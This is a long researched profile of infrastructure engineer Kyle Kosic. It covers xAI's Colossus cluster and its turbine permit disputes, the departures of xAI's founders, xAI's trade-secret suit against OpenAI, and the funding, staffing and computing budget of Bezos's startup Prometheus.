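Gas turbines give off nitrogen oxides, which react in sunlight to form ozone, the main irritant in smog. The area already had too much ozone, and residents with chronic breathing problems complained about the air at a public hearing in April 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which later represented two groups opposed to the turbines, estimated that the turbines emitted 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably have made xAI the largest industrial source in Memphis. The center based its estimate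 on the manufacturers' data, not on measurements at the site, so the true amount depends on how hard xAI ran the turbines.

The legal argument was mostly about whether a temporary turbine needs an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department told NPR that it regulates such generators only if they stay in one place for more than 364 days. The law center argued that federal law contains no such exemption for large turbines.

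In July 2025 the department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines. xAI said its emission controls would make the plant the "lowest emitting of its kind in the country", according to WREG, a Memphis television station. Two weeks later the law center appealed on behalf of the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green. The appeal challenged both the new permit and the department's handling of the turbines that had run without one (NAACP, 2025). xAI replied that all the temporary turbines at the Electrolux site were out of service and only those covered by the permit were running, WREG reported.

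xAI won the appeal. On 15 December 2025, after a seven-hour hearing, the county's Air Pollution Control Board upheld the permit by six votes to one, according to the Tri-State Defender. The next month, however, the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that large gas turbines need permits even for temporary use. The law center took this to mean that there had never been a loophole, as NAACP recorded. That is an opponent's reading, but the agency's position does undercut the 364-day rule under which xAI had run more than 30 turbines. For the original site it came too late to matter much, since those turbines had gone.

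The dispute then moved across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had put turbines for its next data center, Colossus 2. The complaint published by Earthjustice (2026), dated 14 April 2026, concerns 27 turbines without permits that could emit over 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides. In August SpaceX agreed to remove 69 temporary turbines from the area, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026), whose headline adds that the company would replace them with exactly the same kind. In September, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) still described dozens of temporary turbines powering the expansion.

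### Whether Kosic led the infrastructure

The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, wrote that Kosic had led the infrastructure behind Colossus. The dates make this hard to believe. According to his LinkedIn page, he left xAI in April 2024, and OpenAI confirmed to Mathews that he had returned to the company. He left about a month before xAI announced its funding round in late May, so probably in the second half of April.

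| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 March | The Memphis chamber makes its pitch to Musk by video |
| About 22 March | The 122 days of building begin, if they ended when training started |
| April | Kosic leaves xAI |
| About 2 May | The 122 days begin, if they ended when the full cluster came online |
| 5 June | The chamber announces the project |
| About 3 July | The first rack arrives |
| 22 July | Training begins |
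| 2 September | Musk announces that the cluster came online that weekend |

NVIDIA said training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, which gives the rack's arrival date. Kosic had left about two months before that. He was also gone before anyone outside the project had heard the name Colossus, since the chamber was still calling it the "Gigafactory of Compute" in June.

The two possible starting dates come from the figure of 122 days, which Musk, Nvidia and Supermicro have repeated without giving the first day. If the count ended on 22 July, Kosic was there for at most 39 of those days, and if it ended around 1 September, he was there for none of them.

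The 122 days more likely ended in September. In a post on 2 September, Musk said the cluster came online "this weekend" and gave the 122-day figure in the next sentence. TeslaMagz's *xAI’s Grok 3 Goes Live*, a fan site's account of a later product launch, reports that the xAI team chose in April 2024 to build its own data center and then had four months to finish it. That fits May to September well, though a fan site's paraphrase is weak evidence.

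Better evidence comes from the second phase. The team said at the same launch that it doubled the cluster in another 92 days. Counting from 1 September gives 2 December, and Townsend did describe the doubling in early December. Counting from 22 July gives 22 October, but Nvidia wrote on 28 October that xAI was still "in the process of doubling" it. (The second phase may not have begun on the day the first one ended, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

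Some work happened before May. Townsend's call with Musk was on Sunday 10 March, according to Surrett in *Behind the Musk deal*, and Musk reportedly settled on Memphis within about a week. But Quartz reported that xAI was still considering the cloud company Oracle as a partner in May. The project also still needed several approvals, according to the chamber's announcement on 5 June. When Kosic left, xAI had probably chosen a building and was still working out how to equip it.

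The claim is most plausible for this early period, when somebody had to decide how many GPUs to buy, what kind of network to use, and how much power and storage the machine would need. The first servers arrived in early July, so xAI probably placed some orders by April. Kosic was probably consulted, since he was the founder who oversaw infrastructure and the company had only about 100 employees in June, by one estimate that Mathews cites. xAI also got a head start by taking GPUs that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, according to Hetzner, though nothing connects Kosic with that decision.

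Colossus also very likely started with code that Kosic had written or directed, because a small company in a hurry was unlikely to throw away the training system it had described in November 2023.

That would be a real contribution, and it would justify Sherwood News's wording that he "worked on" Colossus, though it isn't the same as leading the infrastructure. The team still had to get 100,000 GPUs to work together, and R&D World mentions mismatched firmware (the software built into each machine), cable problems and occasional flipped bits. Kosic specialized in finding faults like these, but by that summer he was doing it for OpenAI.

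Kosic led infrastructure at xAI, and xAI is known for Colossus, so the claim may have started with a source or reporter combining those two facts.

Brent Mayo, whom The Daily Memphian (2024) called xAI's top executive in Memphis, has the best-documented role in the construction. He was responsible for building out the infrastructure and announced the plan to expand to a million GPUs. Among the founders, Ross Nordeen seems more likely than Kosic to have played a part. Nordeen had talked about data centers, power and cooling when the team introduced itself in 2023, and Mathews found that all the original employees except Kosic still appeared to be at xAI in June 2024. No source shows what Nordeen did in Memphis, though. Uday Ruddarraju later headed infrastructure engineering at xAI, until he too left for OpenAI in 2025.

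Neither Kennedy nor NVIDIA mentions Kosic, but they name almost nobody from xAI, so the omission is weak evidence about his role. Companies have readily claimed credit for Colossus. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, told Fortune (2025) that "Elon and Super Micro" had finished the job in 122 days. NVIDIA wrote that xAI and Nvidia had built it. DDN (2024), a storage company, announced that its data platform had propelled Colossus to "world-class performance", although VAST Data also supplied storage software. People tend to describe roles in such a famous project generously, and this may also be true of the line about Kosic, which appeared two years later and came from unnamed sources.

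### From Grok to Claude

Colossus kept growing after the second phase. By September 2025 it had roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory) and about 30,000 of the newer GB200s. It drew around 300 megawatts. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) still considered it the largest fully operational cluster that could work as a single machine, but noted that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were building clusters of a gigawatt or more. xAI had started building its own, Colossus 2, and the first site became known as Colossus 1.

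On 6 May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and competes with xAI, announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* put the capacity at more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts, available within the month. Anthropic badly needed the extra computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that usage and revenue had grown at a rate of 80-fold a year in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

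Ji reported in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Musk was content to lease the site because xAI had moved its training to Colossus 2. Technical problems were also a reason. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers.

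Both problems hurt a synchronous training run more than they hurt a chatbot service. A chatbot can answer each question on a few servers of the same type, regardless of what the other servers are doing. Anthropic wrote that the new capacity would directly benefit Claude's paying subscribers, which suggests it wanted the site mainly for answering questions.

The Miami Herald (2026), carrying a news agency story, cited an internal memo that put xAI's compute utilization at 11%, and took this as a sign that the company had more chips than it needed. That may be right, but the number is ambiguous. Engineers often use "utilization" for the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful calculation, and even a well-run job gets nowhere near 100%. Meta reported about 40% for its largest Llama 3 run. If the memo used this measure, xAI's chips could have been busy all day running inefficient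 software, which more hardware wouldn't have fixed. Musk brought in people from SpaceX to lead software infrastructure and improve the use of the chips, so he evidently thought software was part of the problem.

SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks after the announcement, in the filing for its stock market listing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total, but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any time is closer to $4 billion.

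A price of $1.25 billion a month for 220,000 GPUs would be about $7.80 per GPU per hour, which would be very expensive for H100s that were mostly one to two years old. The filing covers capacity at Colossus 2 as well as Colossus 1, which partly explains the high figure. It doesn't give the split, so nobody outside the two companies can work out what Anthropic is paying for Colossus 1.

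## Kosic at OpenAI and the departure of xAI's founders, 2024 to 2026

Kosic rejoined OpenAI in May 2024 and was there while xAI filled the Memphis factory with servers. He returned as a "member of technical staff", the title he had held before, which OpenAI gives to both junior and very senior people. The two companies were on bad terms. Musk had sued OpenAI earlier that year, alleging that it had breached its founding agreement, and he dropped the suit in June, as Mathews reported. Neither Kosic nor xAI answered her requests for comment, so his reasons for going back are unknown. eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* classes his exit from xAI as poaching by rivals. That may be right, but nobody has said who approached whom, and he had left OpenAI only a year earlier.

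OpenAI has published one clear record of Kosic's second period there. Its April 2025 announcement of o3 and o4-mini lists him among more than 300 contributors (OpenAI, 2025). The list is alphabetical, gives no roles, and includes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so we can learn much less from it about Kosic's work than from his earlier GPT-4 credit for babysitting training runs.

The two models are a clue to what he may have worked on. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. OpenAI wrote that it had increased the computation for this tenfold. Such a run is harder to operate than ordinary training because some GPUs generate attempts while others update the model, and if either group falls behind,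 the other may have to wait. Kosic's résumé suggests he would have been useful there, but this is a guess.

His name is missing from several other lists. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) credits more than 80 people under "Scaling", where one would expect to find someone who keeps big clusters running, but he isn't among them. He is also missing from the contributor list for o1, the reasoning model before o3, and from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, which came out in August 2025, when he was probably still on the staff. These lists leave people out, and OpenAI thanks unnamed colleagues at the end of the o1 list. Still, if he had led a large part of OpenAI's training infrastructure, his name would probably appear more than once. His team, rank and reasons for leaving again are unpublished.

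### The eleven founders who left Musk

Kosic was the first of xAI's founders to leave. Half of the original twelve had left by 11 February 2026, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026), which is also the source for most of the dates that follow.

| Founder | Left | Destination or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | April 2024 | OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | AI for mathematics, first at the startup Morph |
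| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | His own venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu | 9 February 2026 | Not announced at the time |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | Not announced at the time |

Wu had led the reasoning team, and Ba had led research and safety. Of the other five, Toby Pohlen left in late February, and Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen followed in March, in roughly that order. When news of Kosic's move broke in early April, Sherwood News described Musk as the last co-founder still at the company.

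One founder left in 2024, two in 2025 and eight in the first three months of 2026. Personal reasons explain the early exits well enough. Yang was ill, and Babuschkin wanted to invest. But seven founders left in the eight weeks after SpaceX bought xAI at the start of February, and personal reasons don't usually lead so many people to leave so close together. Their individual reasons may have differed, but the purchase or the changes around it probably set the timing.

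Musk wrote on X in February that he had reorganized xAI to work faster as it grew, and that this had unfortunately meant parting with some people. In March he said more bluntly that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. On this account, he pushed out at least some of the founders.

The founders' own farewell posts were friendlier. Ba thanked Musk and promised to "continue to stay close as a friend of the team". Such posts are poor evidence either way, because shareholders in a company about to go public have a strong reason to be polite about it.

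Musk's version has some support. Nolan describes xAI's lag behind competitors in coding tools, Musk's disappointment with its "companion" chatbots, and reports of internal tension over the pace of work. Those problems might well lead an owner to replace the people in charge. But his version also suits him, since dismissing the founders sounds better to investors than losing them, and it can't explain the four who left before the reorganization.

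Employees who weren't founders were leaving too. Over the previous year xAI had lost its general counsel, its chief financial officer and its head of product engineering, and at least six researchers left at about the same time as Wu and Ba. OpenAI's *Answer and Affirmative Defenses* (2025), a court filing, cites a Wall Street Journal report that xAI executives had clashed with Musk's advisers before leaving. OpenAI was accused of luring people away and wanted a judge to believe that xAI had driven them out, but the newspaper had published its report a week before xAI sued.

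Wealth also removes a reason to put up with a job, though I doubt it makes anybody leave. Startup employees' shares usually vest over four years, and employees who leave keep what has vested. On that schedule, a founder who started in spring 2023 would have had nearly three quarters of their shares by early 2026. SpaceX's purchase valued xAI at $250 billion, so each tenth of a percent of the company was worth $250 million.

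Kosic, however, left about a month before completing his first year. The usual schedule also has a "cliff", which means that someone who leaves within the first year gets nothing. If he had standard terms, he gave up the quarter of his shares that was about to vest, in a company that investors valued at $24 billion a month later. Founders often negotiate better terms, and nobody has published his, so he may have kept many of his shares.

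### Why recruiters wanted infrastructure engineers

In July 2025 OpenAI hired Uday Ruddarraju, xAI's head of infrastructure engineering, and Mike Dalton, an infrastructure engineer at xAI. Both had worked on Colossus. They joined OpenAI's scaling group. GPT-4.5's credits list this kind of work separately from research.

Few people had run a cluster of 100,000 GPUs by then, because few existed. A company building its first one could learn from its own failures or hire someone who had already seen similar ones. At $2 per GPU per hour, such a cluster costs about $1.75 billion a year, so an engineer who gets 1% more useful work out of it saves about $17.5 million a year.

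Sums like this make the pay offers of that period look less strange. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed this, saying that only a few senior people had received offers that large and that the money wasn't all a signing bonus. Spread over four years, $100 million is $25 million a year, or about 1.4% of the cost of running the cluster. This comparison overstates an engineer's value, because a team shares the credit for any such gain and much of it would have come anyway as the hardware became more stable. The most famous offers also went to researchers, and no figure is public for Ruddarraju, Dalton or Kosic.

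### What an engineer may take to a new job

In California, a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving, is generally void. In much of the United States, employers can ask engineers to sign one. California's rule dates from 1872 and is now section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code. In 2008, the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* that the rule covers even narrow restrictions on employees. Since 2024, state law has also barred employers from trying to enforce non-competes in California when the employee signed them elsewhere.

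One exception could matter to founders, because someone who sells a business, or their entire stake in one, can validly promise the buyer not to compete with it. It is not public whether any xAI founder made such a promise to SpaceX. Kosic had left xAI almost two years before its sale to SpaceX.

Trade-secret law limits what information people can take to a new employer. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. It is illegal to take a trade secret by improper means, or to use or disclose it without permission. The new employer can also be liable if it acquires or uses a secret that it knows or should know was obtained improperly.

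An infrastructure engineer's work involves both general skills he can take to a new employer and secrets he can't. At Prometheus, Kosic can use his knowledge that a hung GPU is harder to find than a crashed one, and he can build a tool that looks for hung GPUs, but he can't bring a copy of OpenAI's tool. Details he simply remembers, such as which supplier's cables failed most often, fall in between. A memory can be a trade secret, but proving that someone used it is hard. California courts also refuse to assume that a person in a similar job will inevitably disclose the old employer's secrets.

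### xAI's suit against OpenAI

xAI tested these limits on 24 September 2025, when it sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" meant to get at confidential information, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). Two were engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, whom OpenAI had allegedly enticed with large pay packages to take source code. A third was a senior finance executive whom xAI did not name. Fraiture was not a defendant, as Brittain (2025) noted, and xAI was suing Li separately.

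The part of the complaint closest to Kosic's field concerned data centers. xAI told the court that its "secret sauce" was the speed with which it could build them, and that the finance executive had taken knowledge of how this worked to OpenAI, according to Sherwood News' *Musk’s xAI sues OpenAI alleging theft of trade secrets*. It's odd to call this a secret, because Musk and xAI's suppliers had already described much of the method in public. The remaining secrets were presumably narrower, such as prices, contracts and the order in which xAI did things, and a finance executive might know more about those than an engineer would.

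Within ten days, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case or, failing that, to strike the passages about people whom xAI accused only of joining OpenAI (*Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). xAI then filed a more detailed complaint. According to *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, this made the motion moot and forced OpenAI to start again. The firm thought the new complaint fixed the weakest parts of the old one.

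On 24 February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). xAI had alleged that employees took files and then worked for OpenAI, and it wanted the court to infer that OpenAI had benefited. Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI* places her refusal to draw that inference in a line of California cases, including one from 2010 which held that possessing a secret without using it is not misappropriation.

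The ruling didn't clear the individuals. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a case against the defendant, which here was OpenAI.

xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate. OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees, and Lin refused, saying that xAI should have looked into the facts before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

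The next version of the complaint centered on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it on 15 June, this time without leave to amend. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The ruling matters well beyond Li because technical interviews consist largely of such talk, and someone valued for having kept particular clusters running would have little else to discuss.

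The dismissal of xAI's trade secret lawsuit was Musk's second loss to OpenAI in four weeks. On 18 May a jury had ruled against him in his $150 billion suit over OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit mission, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI appealed. In its opening brief to the Ninth Circuit, filed in August, it argued that Lin had misapplied the federal act and wrongly discounted supporting allegations from former xAI employees, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). It also complained that she had set the bar impossibly high. There is something to this. If OpenAI's recruiters did ask for secrets, the proof would be in OpenAI's own messages, which xAI can't demand until its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. But a lower bar would let any company that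 loses a few engineers search through a competitor's files, and California's rule on non-competes would then protect people much less than it appears to. Appeals of this kind often take a year or more, so a decision before 2027 is unlikely.

Kosic is not among the employees named in press coverage of the suit, and he is unlikely to be one of the eight. He left xAI 17 months before it sued, whereas Lin's order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), describes the eight as having gone to OpenAI "at around the same time". He also left too early to know much about how xAI finished Colossus so quickly.

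## Prometheus's money, staff and computing power, 2024 to 2026

Prometheus began in 2024, about a year before the public heard of it. It started inside Foresite Labs, an incubator that Bajaj led, under the name FL2024-008 Inc, according to 宇航猿 (2026), in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI*. (The author is pseudonymous, and the article is from GeekPark, a Chinese technology outlet.) The company's name looks like a serial number, which would make it the eighth company that Foresite Labs set up that year. Some accounts mistakenly give the founding date as November 2025, when the first news story appeared.

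宇航猿 names few sources, but an offer letter titled "Project Prometheus" supports the early date. *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus to model the* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, describes the letter, and Reuters had seen a copy. In late 2024 Bajaj had dinner near Los Angeles with Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who had worked at Amazon and Nvidia, and her husband, the AI infrastructure engineer Benedikt Jenik. He later discussed the letter with them. Anandkumar would have joined the board, been responsible for the company's scientific vision and been its public face. Together they could have had 35% of the company and a joint salary of $1 million a year, rising to $2 million after three months.

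They stayed with their own startup, Accelerated Understanding. At Prometheus's June 2026 valuation, a 35% stake would have been worth about $14 billion on paper. New shares issued in later funding rounds would have diluted the stake, but even half of it would have been worth about $7 billion.

The letter also listed more than $2 billion in "committed rounds" of funding through Series B, which usually follows the seed and Series A rounds, from investors including Bezos. This fits 宇航猿's report that Bezos put money into the seed round at the end of 2024. He probably wasn't planning to run the company then, since Bajaj offered someone else the role of public face.

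Bezos has since said that he "got so excited" about Prometheus that he became its co-chief executive, according to GeekWire's *Jeff Bezos describes his $38B startup Prometheus for the first time*. That may be the only reason, but Bajaj had also just failed to recruit the leader he wanted, and a famous replacement would have made it much easier to raise billions.

The New York Times revealed the company's existence on 17 November 2025, citing three people familiar with it, as Lichtenberg recounted in *Jeff Bezos is reportedly becoming a CEO again* (2025). By then Prometheus had $6.2 billion, partly from Bezos, making it one of the best-funded young startups in the world, according to The Decoder's *Jeff Bezos launches Project Prometheus, a $6.2 billion AI bet*. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) describes this money as the Series A and Bezos as its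 largest backer. His exact share is not public.

That same month Prometheus quietly bought General Agents, a small laboratory co-founded by Sherjil Ozair, formerly of Google DeepMind and Tesla. General Agents made AI that operates a computer in real time, as a person would. This probably appealed to Prometheus because engineers spend much of their day using design and simulation programs, and an agent that can use those programs saves the company from having to replace them all at once.

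### Adding up the money

| Date | Money | Valuation | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2025 | $6.2 billion disclosed | | Just over 120 |
| February 2026 | | $30 billion | |
| April 2026 | | | "Hundreds" |
| Before the June round | | $38 billion | |
| June 2026 | $12 billion round | $41 billion | About 150 |
| November 2026 | $14.5 billion in total | | About 250 |

Bezos and Bajaj announced the $12 billion Series B on 11 June 2026. The investors were JPMorgan, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, DST Global, Arch Venture Partners and Bezos. The two men also gave interviews about the company, which they had rarely discussed in public.

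The Financial Times put the valuation at $30 billion in February, and four months later it was $41 billion. The increase may have come almost entirely from the money investors had just put in, rather than from a higher opinion of the company's work. Published valuations usually include new money. If this one does, the business was worth $29 billion without it, about the same as in February, and the investors bought 29% of the company.

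The totals are harder to reconcile. The two rounds add up to $18.2 billion, but 宇航猿 reports that Bezos, speaking on stage in November, put the sum raised so far at about $14.5 billion. The missing $3.7 billion is far too much for rounding. (It also has nothing to do with Deutscher (2026), in *Jeff Bezos' Prometheus raises $12B to accelerate industrial engineering projects*, giving the first sum as $6.1 billion.)

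The most likely explanation is that some of the money was counted in both rounds. 宇航猿 writes that the $12 billion included some earlier funding arrangements. Investors in a large round often promise a sum and pay it in installments. If Prometheus had received $2.5 billion of the original $6.2 billion by June and then counted the other $3.7 billion as part of the new round, the total would be $2.5 billion plus $12 billion, or $14.5 billion, which matches the November figure. The phrase "committed rounds" in the offer letter suggests that Prometheus had relied on promises of this kind from the start.

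The $14.5 billion could instead be the cash received so far, with a separate $3.7 billion promised, which would make $18.2 billion the correct total of commitments. 宇航猿 may also have inferred the overlap from the same arithmetic, without a source. In both cases, $14.5 billion is the better figure for what Prometheus had to spend by November.

### Counting and recruiting the staff

The April report of "hundreds" of employees doesn't fit the other counts. Press reports in December 2025 put the staff at just over 120, and Bezos and Bajaj told Axios in June that it was around 150. If Prometheus had at least 200 people in April, it would have lost about a quarter of them by June, while preparing to raise $12 billion, without anyone noticing. The Financial Times's source more likely counted contractors or people who had accepted offers, or overstated the number.

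By November the company did have "hundreds" of employees. It had about 250, so it had added about 100 in five months, compared with about 30 in the six months before.

宇航猿 gives the fullest description of these people. The AI researchers came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The engineers came from aerospace, chemistry, materials, energy and marine work, and others had been at Waymo, Red Bull's Formula One technology arm and the game-engine division of Epic Games. (A game engine computes how objects move and collide many times a second, so its programmers know a good deal about fast, approximate physics.) The chief scientist for the US Army's ground systems and Chase Johnson, a former lawyer at the weapons maker Anduril, are advisers. 宇航猿 takes this as a sign that Prometheus intends to work for the defense industry, which is plausible, but two advisers are weak evidence for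 it.

Salaries can't account for much of the budget. Anandkumar and Jenik would have earned $1 million each at the higher rate. If all 250 employees earned that much, salaries would total $250 million a year, less than 2% of the money raised.

### Rivals for researchers and capital

Researchers who want to apply AI to the physical world have several alternatives to Prometheus. One is Periodic Labs, co-founded by former OpenAI research vice president Liam Fedus, which raised a $300 million seed round to discover new materials with AI and automated laboratories. Bezos has invested in both companies, which want to hire many of the same people.

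Yann LeCun's AMI Labs and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs work on world models, which learn how scenes and objects behave in space. Prometheus aims to design products, so it competes with them more for scientists than for customers. Accelerated Understanding is a closer competitor. Anandkumar and Jenik are selling businesses an AI for physics, and computing companies have already supplied them with clusters.

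Prometheus will compete with companies that already sell engineering tools, but it has no public release date for its own. Deutscher names PhysicsX, a startup that automates simulation, and the established software makers Autodesk, Synopsys and Cadence, which have all added AI to their design programs.

Prometheus has far more money than the startups. Its first $6.2 billion was about 20 times Periodic Labs's seed round. After the news of Prometheus came out, Musk called Bezos a "copycat" on X, as Hoffman recalled in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* (2026).

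Prometheus also has no corporate ties to Amazon or to Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, although he described Blue Origin to Axios as a case study for a customer. On 17 November 2026, when Bezos and Bajaj appeared together at a Semafor conference in Menlo Park, California, somebody asked Bezos whether he would combine the three companies. "That's such a funny idea," he replied, and added that he didn't see it "right now", as Tiarsmith reported in *Such A Funny Idea* (2026). Bezos is still Amazon's executive chairman and could easily have ruled it out, so he may want to keep the option.

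### The holding company

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Bezos and Bajaj were seeking tens of billions of dollars to buy industrial companies that AI was likely to disrupt. A separate holding company would make the purchases. Later reports put the fundraising goal as high as $100 billion, nearly seven times what Prometheus itself has raised. 宇航猿 adds that the two men approached sovereign wealth funds in Singapore and the Middle East, and lists engineering, construction and manufacturing firms as the targets. Hoffman compares the holding company to Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway and says it might also build new competitors.

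One motive is to obtain data. Bezos and Bajaj acknowledged to Axios that there is no internet of manufacturing data for an AI to learn from, and much manufacturing knowledge was never written down. At the November conference Bezos gave the example of precision casting, in which experienced workers look for cracks in X-ray images and then add insulation to particular parts of the mold, largely by trial and error. An owner can install sensors and decide what to record, whereas a software supplier would have to persuade the factory's management to record all this.

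Manufacturers are careful about new design tools because a badly designed valve, for example, can burst. A company owned by the holding company could be the first customer. It would try the tools early, and its results could persuade other manufacturers to use them.

The financial motive is probably the largest. Take a manufacturer that earns $50 million a year and is worth ten times its earnings, or $500 million. Suppose Prometheus's tools save it $25 million a year. A software supplier might be able to charge a fifth of that saving, $5 million a year. An owner keeps all $25 million, and at the same multiple the company is now worth $750 million. (These figures are invented, but private equity firms make the same kind of calculation.)

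But the manufacturer keeps the saving only while its competitors don't have the tools. Once they do, they can cut prices, and most of the $25 million goes to the people who buy the valves. Prometheus therefore has a reason to give the holding company's factories better or earlier tools than its other customers get. Those customers will know this, and few manufacturers would want to give their test results to a supplier whose sister company owns their competitor.

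In November, Bezos said that Prometheus couldn't be a walled garden and would have to work with thousands of outside companies, according to 宇航猿. He also advised companies with unique data never to share it, though he reportedly wanted to raise $100 billion partly to get access to such data. Bajaj said that Prometheus generates most of its training data by simulation and so needs less from manufacturers.

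Bezos also said in November that Prometheus would invest in some of the traditional companies that use its tools, and so share in their gains. This sounds much more modest than buying them. It could be a replacement for the holding company or just the part of the plan he was willing to discuss. In June he and Bajaj had refused to talk about the larger plan. There has been no report since of a completed fund or a purchase, so the $100 billion remains a reported ambition.

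### Engineers' and factory jobs

The objection is that this will put engineers and factory workers out of work. The best figures supporting it come from Bezos himself, who told Hoffman that something which takes 100 engineers ten years might instead take ten engineers one year. That would cut 1,000 years of engineering work to ten. If it happened across the economy, the world would have to develop 100 times as many products to keep the same number of engineers busy.

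In interviews in May and June 2026, Bezos predicted that cheaper invention would cause a labor shortage. He argued that if the cost of inventing something falls to a tenth, more than ten times as many opportunities will appear. He expects that couples who both work now will be able to live on one income, and told CNBC that AI gives workers a "bulldozer instead of a shovel". Bajaj makes the same case less dramatically, saying people imagine far more things than they can currently afford to build.

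Bezos is assuming what economists call very elastic demand, meaning that people buy so much more when the price falls that total spending goes up. This has happened before, most obviously with computing. It is more plausible for products that small companies can't afford to develop today, such as specialized sensors or medical devices, than for jet engines. Airlines need a limited number of engine designs, and each new one has to pass years of testing that companies can't skip just by using AI.

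Hoffman offers some support for Bezos. She cites an estimate from the consulting firm PwC that AI will contribute $15 trillion to economic growth by 2030, most of it from people buying more and newer goods and the rest from productivity gains. That would mean more products, but the estimate doesn't show how many people will be employed in making them.

Factory workers have less reason to be reassured. Manufacturing employs about 8% of US workers outside farming. Prometheus isn't automating factories, according to Axios, but Bezos accepts that its tools could be used to design factories and robots. The holding company would make this concern more pressing, because a new owner who has paid for future savings has to achieve them, often by cutting wage costs first. A general labor shortage in ten years wouldn't help a machinist who loses a job next year in a town with one large employer.

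Bezos's record at Amazon isn't reassuring either. 宇航猿 points out that over the past year the company cut tens of thousands of jobs while its chief executive, Andy Jassy, pushed automation. But Amazon still employs more than 1.5 million people, many of them in kinds of warehouse work that barely existed before online shopping. Bezos may be right about the total number of jobs but wrong about how most current workers will fare.

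### Kosic's computing budget

Prometheus runs its own large GPU cluster and buys more capacity from other providers, according to Bezos and Bajaj's June interview with Hoffman, the best source on this. The April report had not made clear whether Prometheus owned or rented its computers. The cluster's size and the providers' names are not public. Bezos said that computing power was "absolutely" in short supply and would probably stay that way for some time.

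There is no report that Prometheus rents GPUs from Amazon, though Amazon would be an obvious supplier. Amazon rents out GPUs on a huge scale and is investing roughly $220 billion this year, largely in AI, according to Tiarsmith. Prometheus has no corporate ties to Amazon but could rent from it like any other customer. However, Amazon has other large customers to serve, including Anthropic, which has committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud.

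宇航猿 wrote in November that Kosic was personally in charge of computing infrastructure and had committed a large part of the company's funding to computing purchases. No other source connects him with specific purchases. The spending itself has somewhat better support, because Deutscher wrote in June that Prometheus would reportedly use most of the $12 billion for computing infrastructure. It is also plausible, since a company of 250 people has little else to spend $14.5 billion on. Kosic probably runs this work, given why the company hired him. It is less clear that he decides how much to spend, because the chief executives and the board normally make commitments of several billion dollars, with someone like Kosic advising on what to buy.

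### The building in West Oakland

In August 2026, news came out that Prometheus had leased an industrial building in West Oakland. KALW's *Jeff Bezos-led AI company leases warehouse in West Oakland* (2026), crediting the San Francisco Business Times, gives the address as 1960 Mandela Parkway. The space is about 100,000 square feet in the former American Steel complex, where Tesla has also taken a lease.

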